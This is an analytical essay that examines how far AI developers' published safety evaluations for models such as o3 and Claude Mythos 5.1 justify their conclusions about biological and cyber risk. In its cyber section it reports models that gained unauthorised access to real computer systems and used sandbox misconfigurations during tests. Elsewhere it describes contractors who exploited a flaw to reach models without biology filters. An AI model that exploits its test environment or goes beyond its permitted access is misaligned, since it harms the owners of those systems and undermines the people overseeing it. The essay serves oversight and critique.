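OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The claim to test is that the model did not reach the High threshold in biology, which OpenAI described as meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, made that decision. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that several tests indicated OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of the High level.

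OpenAI reported four biology tests.

| Test | Human comparison | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | None stated | Above 20% at every stage with refusals trained out; OpenAI considered the test close to saturation |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above it, but so was the much older GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions in an open-ended version | 54% (experts' consensus); 42% (median expert) | Every version below 54%; only the one with web access and no refusals did better than 42% |
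| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (experts' consensus); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI does not explain how it reached its conclusion from these scores, what results would have changed its mind, or how it thinks test scores translate into real help for an attacker. He thought the scores seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly did not rule them out.

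He overstates the scores a little when he writes that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the human experts on the last three tests. On ProtocolQA, most versions of the model did worse than the median expert, and on tacit knowledge, all of them fell short of the consensus score. OpenAI therefore had some evidence for its conclusion.

The evidence still doesn't meet the two conditions for a reassuring test. The 19 people who set the ProtocolQA baseline all had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and their median score was about 42%. A model could score slightly lower and still know far more about failed experiments than a novice. The difference could also be due to chance. A score of 40% on 108 questions, for example, has a 95% interval of about 31% to 49%, which excludes the experts' consensus score but includes their median.

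OpenAI calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each question. This method measures how much the score would vary if the model took the same test again, but largely ignores how much it would vary with different questions. OpenAI warned that the intervals could therefore be too narrow on small tests. For a claim about what a model can do in the world, the choice of questions usually matters more, because an attacker's questions will differ from the 108 on the test.

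The company also described its results as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers had missed. This caution is sensible, and most developers could say the same, but it fits awkwardly with the main claim. A model on the cusp of a threshold may already be over it if the tests underestimated its abilities even slightly.

OpenAI had good reason to withhold most of the questions and grading instructions, though seeing them might change a specialist's view of how hard the tests were. Of the information left out, the reasoning that connects the scores to the rating is the most likely to reverse the claim. If OpenAI had written that it would rate a model High once the model beat the experts' consensus on both ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, any reader could have confirmed that o3 had not done so and argued about whether the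 rule was strict enough.

Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, as a precaution. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, also from AI Lab Watch, finds that the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, and criticizes OpenAI for still not explaining why o3 did not give meaningful help. Similar scores had led to different ratings, so something other than the published scores must have made the difference. It could have been the agent's ability to use tools, better safeguards that made a High rating easier to accept, or growing caution, since OpenAI had predicted in April that its models would soon cross the threshold. All three are plausible, and a reader can't tell from the two cards which one explains the difference.

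The scores in the o3 card are therefore compatible with both OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was below High and the opposite conclusion. Anyone who accepted OpenAI's conclusion was relying on the judgment of the Safety Advisory Group.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

The benchmarks were even less reassuring by September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. The model passed Anthropic's marks for notable capability on both long virology tasks, on VCT and on two newer tests related to novel weapons. It fell below the mark on only one automated biology test, which involves designing DNA that gets past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic has doubts about that test's validity and plans to drop it.

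The company nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The same month, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for this conclusion. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on a few experts' opinions and should have had an independent party check them.

Anthropic claims only that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process of developing a new weapon, from design to deployment. It holds this judgment "with some uncertainty", and it gave the model the same expanded biological safeguards as its predecessor, Mythos 5. A reader can accept the claim and still think that the model would be a serious help to a team developing such a weapon.

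Experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 meant guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The description of a 4 closely matches the wording of CB-2. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. Several 4s would presumably have counted against Anthropic's conclusion, but the company does not say how many it would have taken.

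Anthropic openly builds the asymmetry that Ho and Berg describe into its automated tests of novel-weapon skills. It calls success on these tests a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the ability to design biological sequences. Failure would have supported the conclusion that the model was below CB-2, but the model succeeded, which left the question open.

**The weaknesses that decided it.** Anthropic therefore relies on what the model did badly, and names four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

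- It rarely came up with ideas that reviewers found new, and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, presented plans too optimistically and overlooked how errors add up over a long project.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers that it cited, although it almost never invented a citation.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and wrote plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

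Anthropic later relied on these weaknesses when it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. They are specific enough for another expert to look for, whereas OpenAI described none this specific for o3. They also reasonably support the conclusion, because a team that needs a leading specialist to catch the model's mistakes has not replaced that specialist with the model.

In one of the newer tests, models had to predict a measured property of RNA sequences and design new ones that scored well. Anthropic compared the results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of them at prediction, and Anthropic concludes that it matches the best. This is a strong baseline for a system card, but the people in it were good at one computational task, while CB-2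 concerns specialists who can also verify, produce and deploy what they design.

Another baseline gives the opposing view more support than Anthropic's conclusion might suggest. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees. The model seems to have replaced much of what an ordinary specialist contributes. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on how much more a world-leading specialist would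 contribute, which an exercise with five teams and one defensive problem can't establish.

The reviewers suspect that Anthropic did not draw out the model's full ability on the RNA test. People were told to spend two to three hours on it, while each attempt by the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text that models process). The reviewers price a million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those rates, an expert's wages alone for two to three hours would be $300 to $750.

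Anthropic's own results give the suspicion some support. In a second version of the test, models had twice as many tokens, up to 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports of earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the earlier reports may account for all of the improvement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger budget. The reviewers ask Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows, which would measure that effect directly.

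Better elicitation alone probably would not reverse the conclusion here. Anthropic already accepts that the model performs at the top human level on this task, and an even higher score would still be necessary but not sufficient for the opposite conclusion.

A problem with the expert sessions affects the conclusion more directly. Participants generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse. Anthropic suspects that the four weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released model. The evidence for placing the model below the threshold therefore comes largely from a version that may make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic says that it readily observes similar weaknesses in the released model, and that the issue modestly reduces its confidence. It reports no ratings of the released model that would show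 how large the difference is.

Three experts rated the model on chemical weapons. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0, the lowest score on the scale. Averaging these ratings would hide the main finding, that the experts disagreed about whether the model was nearly as good as a specialist or no better than a textbook. They may have tried different tasks or been more or less skilled at using the model.

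The absence of a top score is also weaker evidence when the panel is small. If 63% of all suitable experts would give a model a 4, three experts chosen at random would still all give it some other score about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So three ratings without a 4 are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 63% of such experts giving one. With ten experts, that upper limit falls to 26%. Real panels are not random samples, and these experts' comments make it unlikely that most of their colleagues would have given a 4. But the calculation supports the reviewers' request for more experts, especially in chemistry.

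The reviewers also worry that if models keep improving quickly, Anthropic may have to decide on a release before enough experts have had time to form a view. Sessions with experts take a long time, and the company had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

The public cannot read the experts' scenarios, the transcripts of their sessions or their full comments. Anthropic has an excellent reason to keep these private, as they are attempts to plan catastrophic attacks, but the conclusion depends on them. A virologist who read the transcripts might find that the panel had dismissed a new and workable idea. That could reverse the conclusion, because one such idea could matter more than any of the published scores.

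The case for an independent check is strongest here because the material is too dangerous to publish, readers cannot judge the conclusion without it, and the conclusion depends on opinion. Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 to test the model's ability to do AI research, but disclosed no comparable outside assessment of its conclusion about chemical and biological capabilities. Outsiders did serve as participants and graders in the testing. The reviewers want an attestation from someone who can see all the evidence and ask follow-up questions.

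The reviewers' position seems right on the published evidence. The four weaknesses are good reasons to think that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 as Anthropic defines it, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

### How much a bare statement should change a reader's mind

When readers can't see the decisive evidence, they have only the developer's statement. The more likely the developer would have been to make that statement even if it were false, the less reason readers have to believe it. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to under-report biological risk or test for it too little, because a finding of danger brings extra safeguards and delay.

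In a second invented example, a reader thinks, before reading a card, that there is a 20% chance the model has crossed a threshold. They believe the developer would say "not crossed" 95% of the time if the model had not crossed it, and half the time if it had, because of weak tests, wishful thinking or dishonesty. The developer then says "not crossed".

Out of 1,000 such models, about 200 would have crossed the threshold, and the developer would say "not crossed" for 100 of them. It would also say "not crossed" for 760 of the 800 that had not. So 100 of the 860 "not crossed" statements would be false, and the chance that this model has crossed the threshold is 100 ÷ 860, or about 12%.

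Now suppose that a reviewer who has seen all the evidence must approve the statement, so that a false "not crossed" reaches the public only 10% of the time. The reviewer never blocks a true one. That leaves 20 false statements and 760 true ones, so the chance that a published statement is false falls to 20 ÷ 780, or about 3%.

| Who stands behind "not crossed" | False statements | True statements | Chance that the threshold has been crossed |
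|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody the reader can trust: the developer says it every time | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The developer alone | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| The developer and a reviewer with full access | 20 | 760 | 3% |

The first row shows the extreme case, a developer that would say "not crossed" whatever it found. Its statement carries no information, so the reader should stay at 20%. Confident language doesn't change any of these figures. They depend on whether the developer would have reported bad news, and readers can look for signs that it would. A developer that has previously announced that its models crossed a threshold has shown that it is willing to report bad news. If a developer says in advance what result would refute its claim, a false statement is harder to get away with, because anyone can compare the score with the rule.

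The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting estimate, so two people who agree completely about a company's honesty can still disagree about its model. Someone who started at 50% would be at about 34% after hearing from the developer alone, and at about 10% after also hearing from the reviewer.

All the percentages are made up, and nobody has measured how often AI developers or their reviewers miss a crossed threshold. The 10% depends on the reviewer being competent, having enough time and being free to object. If the reviewer sees only evidence the developer selected, the true figure could be much closer to 50%.

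### What no reader can recover from the public text

A reader cannot discover tests that a developer ran but never mentioned, or learn whether the developer settled on its interpretation before or after it saw the scores. Nor can a reader find out how hard the experts tried to get help from the model, what they argued about, or whether a different panel would have been more alarmed. Reviewers who see private material may not be reassured either. METR saw some for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not find the company's conclusion adequately supported.

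Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings the company did not offer to customers. Simula considers such practices common among the leading developers, and rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for what it discloses about comparisons between models.

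Simula also reports that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to the user. An outsider who pays for access and repeats a published test may therefore be measuring the safeguard's effect, and could learn little from a low score about what the same model can do for someone who has the safeguard switched off.

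## Does withholding hide risks that the reports understate?

A developer can understate a model's risk without publishing a false sentence. It chooses which tests to run, which routes to harm to consider, where to set the threshold and what to redact, all for a product it wants to sell. Each choice may be defensible, but if staff settle most close calls towards lower risk, the errors add up, and the people who draft the report may believe its conclusion. Outsiders can't correct for this when the public text leaves out the reasoning, as OpenAI's card for o3 largely did.

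An estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how wide a range these judgments allow. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) goes through the estimate, which concerns novel biological weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that any one hostile group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%. It gives each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and puts the chance that the weapon is then released, deliberately or accidentally, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the risk per decade that thezvi reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, although no single step varies by more than a factor of ten.

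thezvi thinks several of the inputs are far too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He can make that argument because Anthropic printed the numbers. The rating that comes out at the end is the word "low", and he notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The same report includes the best-documented case of a risk that a developer had understated, the eleven-month lapse in the biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. It lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced the 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors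 vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by CB-1.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have caught, so no warnings built up for anyone to notice. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as very low. Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected the rating to low.

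To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

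Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

The review is least thorough where an attacker would most likely have been. In a footnote, Anthropic says that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red teamers are paid to ask for dangerous help, so an attacker's real requests would have looked like ordinary work. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, finding nothing concerning in those 30 would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. There is no evidence that any existed, but reading all 378 would have been little work for a company of Anthropic's size.

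Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short, since it believes a weapons project would need sustained help. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day, and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself cites this possibility when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to rud.is' security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says some weapons work looks harmless one request at a time and becomes visible only across many. Reviewers checking separate transcripts could miss that pattern unless they also grouped them by person. thezvi adds that an attacker stuck on a single problem might need only one conversation.

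The February rating was wrong because it was supposed to describe what could happen, and the company had left 50,000 people out of the calculation. Most contractors were presumably doing their assigned tasks, and Anthropic is probably right that nothing terrible happened.

### What an outsider could have caught

Both the public and full versions of the February report omitted the classifier gap because the drafters had not considered the route, not because anyone had redacted it. Someone at Anthropic must have set up the flag, and some engineers may have known what it did, but nothing published suggests that this knowledge reached the people who rated the risk.

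A reviewer who only read the unredacted text would therefore have missed the gap. One who could ask questions might have found it by asking which traffic the classifiers ran on and how Anthropic knew. Reviewers sometimes get such access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about the February report, as well as five passages missing from the public version, but it covered the automation of research, not biology. Even a good question would have helped only if Anthropic had checked its systems before answering. A more reliable method would be to take a test request that should trigger the classifiers, send it through every route into the model, and see which routes let it pass.

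In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a smaller failure on the same platforms. Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi also concluded from the August report that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. Both examples suggest that outsiders who can probe a system, or who hear from people inside it, can learn things the developer doesn't know.

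Other parts of the August report do involve withholding. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights and redacts the caveats on six of them, without saying which six. Public readers know that most of the controls have exceptions but not how serious the exceptions are, so the public version is bound to look somewhat more reassuring than the full one. Anthropic has a good reason for the redaction, since a list of exceptions would help a thief. Here, a reviewer with the full text could settle whether the exceptions undermine the company's conclusion. The company also redacted one incident in full.

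Anthropic says that because it found the classifier gap, it now thinks there are more likely to be similar problems it doesn't know about. Better redaction rules would not reveal any such problems.

### The new threshold for novel weapons

Until May 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May, changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently a barrier to developing such weapons.

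In footnotes, Anthropic says the team using the model might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The model would replace world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, from a pool that might number in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline makes the threshold stricter in one respect, because Anthropic can't excuse a new model by saying that last year's model already gave the same help.

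Anthropic generally explains such changes by saying that it expects its thresholds to evolve as it learns more, and hopes they will become increasingly specific. In the system card for Opus 4.8, it presented this change as a clarification. That description has some merit, because "significantly help" has no clear boundary, and a model that saves a biologist a week of reading could arguably meet it. The new text gives experts a more definite criterion to test.

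The new threshold is also harder to reach, which thezvi objected to in May. He accepts substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering no other. Five biology case studies in Anthropic's September report on misuse illustrate the concern. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, they involved working scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. It could not tell whether the people behind them meant harm, although The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports signs that one project was for a military research body. A scientist at such a body may need only a fast and knowledgeable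 assistant, not a replacement for a world-leading specialist, and that kind of help fits the old wording much better than the new.

The most telling evidence is in the August risk report, where Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. A model that gives these people significant uplift would seem to be "significantly helping" them, so the same finding would probably have put the models at or over the threshold as previously worded. The timing is also awkward, because the new wording took effect shortly before Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 in June.

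Anyone who reads the report closely can find both the uplift and the change, so Anthropic did not withhold them. But most people see only the conclusion, and "CB-2 not reached" now rules out less than it did in April.

Anthropic gained little practical freedom from the change. For a model past CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and it promises to research the most worrying routes to a weapon and share the findings with policymakers. It already applies the wider biological safeguards to its recent Mythos models. Declaring the threshold crossed would have been more awkward because Anthropic would have been admitting that its security against theft fell short of its own advice. It recommends that the whole industry guard models past CB-2 with security roughly at SL4, a demanding level defined by the think tank RAND, but does not promise to do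 so on its own. Its weights are still under ASL-3 protections, which are not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

thezvi now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crosses a threshold and seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold. If a model stays just below one and is obviously dangerous, he expects the developer to act as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions this way. He would still like a much higher bar for loosening a rule, particularly when a release is pending, since that is when people are most likely to rationalise.

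### Cyber scores from faulty test environments

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as is normal in capability tests, and an outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

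Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts. Congressman Greg Casar (2026), who has pressed the company for details, says the search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar says Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and complains that it has not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test they cover. thezvi describes the same figure as the number of runs in which a model had unintended internet access. The difference matters for estimating how many published scores are in doubt.

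An unintended internet connection can distort a score in either direction. A model might look up a published solution, so that its score overstates what it can do unaided. It might also score too low because it wastes attempts on a system outside the exercise, or because the intended target was offline. These faults make the results less certain and weaken comparisons between models tested with and without a connection, but they don't directly support the complaint that developers understate danger. For judging real attacks, a score achieved with internet access may even be more realistic, because attackers have the internet too.

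Models got into someone else's system in three of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, which is far too few to move an average score. That count leaves out any runs in which a model used the connection without getting into another system, and testers would need to know how many there were to correct a score. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of" (a sandbox is the sealed environment in which a test runs). None led to a break-in elsewhere, but a model that used one may have completed its task in a way the testers didn't intend.

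Suppose a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that it used an outside connection in eight of its successes and went after the wrong target in five of its failures. Its score in a properly sealed test could have been from 52 to 65. A developer could publish that range, and name the tests it applied to, without helping attackers. Anthropic's post of 31 August describes new monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers, but doesn't say whether any published cyber score needs correcting. The company may not have been able to tell at the time, since it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after each test.

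The larger gap in cyber is scope. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so the August risk report has no chapter on them and gives no rating that readers could judge to be too low. rud.is points out that cyber incidents nevertheless drove more of the changes in the report than anything else. thezvi understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but finds the exclusion odd.

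### What disclosure by choice can answer

Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. A company trying to hide risk would not have disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months, or later corrected a favourable rating. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival about its own safeguards. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, was modestly reassured by this one because it contained so many embarrassing facts that the company could have withheld.

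Developers have also erred on the side of caution when the evidence was unclear, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Such caution can block harmless requests. Fable 5's biology classifier turned away so many that Anthropic retrained it after launch, as the company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

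Disclosure by one developer can also help others find problems. Anthropic looked for faults in its cyber tests because OpenAI had admitted to a fault of its own, and Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic systematically buries bad news, but it does much less to answer the complaint about who makes the choices. thezvi's verdict openly assumes that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". No number of published failures can confirm that, because the company may have left others out.

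Anthropic also decides when to disclose information and how much. It corrected the February rating on 14 August, about four months after the gap had closed, having released Mythos 5 in the meantime. On 10 August, members of Congress led by Casar wrote to ask for the logs of the three cyber incidents. Anthropic replied two weeks later without providing the logs or, by Casar's account, fully answering most of the questions. It did say that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objects that nobody outside the company can test this while the logs remain private. He is a political critic, and raw logs of real intrusions may well contain details that should stay private. Still, an independent party could check the claim without making the logs public, and Anthropic says it plans to work with METR on a review.

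Readers can infer little from Anthropic's openness about developers that publish less. When another developer reports no gap in its safeguards, it may have none, it may not have looked, or it may have found one and not disclosed it. Ranking companies by how many failures they admit would put the most forthcoming one last, and companies that expect to be judged that way have a reason to look less hard for failures.

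An outside review that the company's management could not decline would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one for any risk report, but did not do so in August.

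## Does withholding let developers overstate danger?

A developer can also gain by making its model look more dangerous than it is. Investors and customers may think a model that can break into any computer is worth paying for. Governments alarmed by such a model may pass rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small rival can't. Buyers normally find out whether a product does what its developer claims, but most can't try a model that its developer calls too dangerous to sell. If the developer also withholds the evidence on safety grounds, critics have little to check.

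The suspicion that withholding lets developers overstate danger dates from 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The model proved harmless, although thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that the concern was highly reasonable at the time. Outsiders can now compare several newer claims of danger with evidence that came out later.

### The flaws that Anthropic could not describe

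On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, but kept from the public. Under Project Glasswing, these partners were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers got a similar model. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They say it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but they could describe hardly any of them because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

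That is a good reason, but as Carlini and colleagues admit, it makes some of their claims "difficult to verify".

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complain that the public saw only a "highlight reel". They want to know how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also raise plausible alarms about code that is already correct, so skilled people have to check the results. Schneier and Lie add that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, but they still regard the decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness". They ask for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

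Anthropic could have provided the requested overall figures without helping attackers, because a false-alarm rate doesn't reveal where the real flaws are. Carlini and colleagues had partly answered the request. For errors in how a program uses memory, a standard tool can confirm a crash automatically, and they had not yet found a false alarm of this kind in the video library FFmpeg. They concede that they had no such check for logic errors, like a login page that lets the wrong person in.

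Schneier was less patient by June, when he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". A reader of his blog replied that without those details Schneier couldn't know the claim was untrue. The reader had a point, because when a developer withholds the evidence, critics can't prove that it exaggerated, and a developer that didn't exaggerate can't easily show it.

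*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, goes further and calls the Glasswing consortium "regulatory capture dressed up poorly as restraint". It also objects that the seven pages on cybersecurity in the 244-page system card contain no count of unknown flaws and no list of identified ones. Carlini and colleagues gave some counts in their separate account, but readers of the card alone would have missed them.

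Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* emphasizes that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews. In 89% of those reviews, Anthropic's contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as Claude had. Anthropic sent its human reviewers the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 may not resemble the rest. The sample is large enough, since 198 reports chosen at random would give a 95% interval of about 84% to 93%, however many thousands remained.

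In one of the most quoted results, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned known flaws in a version of Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic qualified this result separately, in the system card, explaining that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that nearly all the full successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired. Without those two flaws, the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%. Anthropic withheld nothing here, but readers who saw only the headline figure would have overestimated what the model could do to an up-to-date browser.

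Anthropic published a hash for many of the undescribed flaws so that its hidden claims could be checked later. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and almost any change to the document produces a different code. Once the maker has repaired a flaw, Anthropic can publish the original report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from April. Carlini and colleagues promised to do this within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A match shows that the report existed in April and hasn't been changed since, but someone still has to read the report to judge whether it is correct.

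Anthropic later moved to a public ledger and says it never removes a hash from it, even if it withdraws the finding. Under that policy, it can't quietly drop its mistakes and reveal only its successes. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in an unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. By November, Anthropic had listed a similar flaw in Firecracker, which does the same job. Checking the published hash would show whether they are the same flaw, as they may be.

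### What the later counts showed

About five weeks after Schneier and Lie's essay, Anthropic released the overall figures they had asked for. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software and had itself rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Patrick Garrity checked the ledger about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives figures up to 2 November.

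| Date (2026) | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's contractors | 198 reports | Same severity as Claude's rating in 89% |
| May | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| About September | The software's maintainers | Ledger entries with ratings from both Claude and a maintainer | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers 51.3% |
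| November | Outside security firms | 6,376 flaws of all severities | 94.2% real |

The flaws were mostly real, which largely answers the worry about false alarms. Reviewers agreed less often with the severity ratings, and the software's maintainers agreed least. The groups of reviewers rated different samples, and maintainers may play down faults in their own work. Still, Claude's ratings were probably too high, and Anthropic's early claims relied on them. Its May projection of nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code already allowed for this, since it applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202.

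The November figures also need care because they include flaws found by other Claude models. The flaws counted as "real" include some that had already been reported and some that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they pose little practical risk. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 were sent without a check by an outside firm.

Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been repaired. Openwall (2026) recorded that 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had been repaired by 22 May. By November, the figure was 629 of 5,087 (12%). A low repair rate is weak evidence that the flaws were trivial, because volunteers maintain much of this software and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Garrity's figure of 0.8% is more misleading, because he divides the repaired flaws by all 26,153 candidates, most of which had never reached a maintainer.

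Garrity's other findings are harder to explain away. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as repaired by their makers, while its ledger listed only 202. The ledger also contained more withdrawn findings (245) than repaired ones. He suspects AI helped compile the ledger and people did not check it closely enough. He also says tools like Claude are incredibly valuable for finding flaws, so his complaint is more about Anthropic's records than the technology.

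### What the UK government's test confirms

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no model to sell. In one test, the model attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show how well it would attack the equipment itself.

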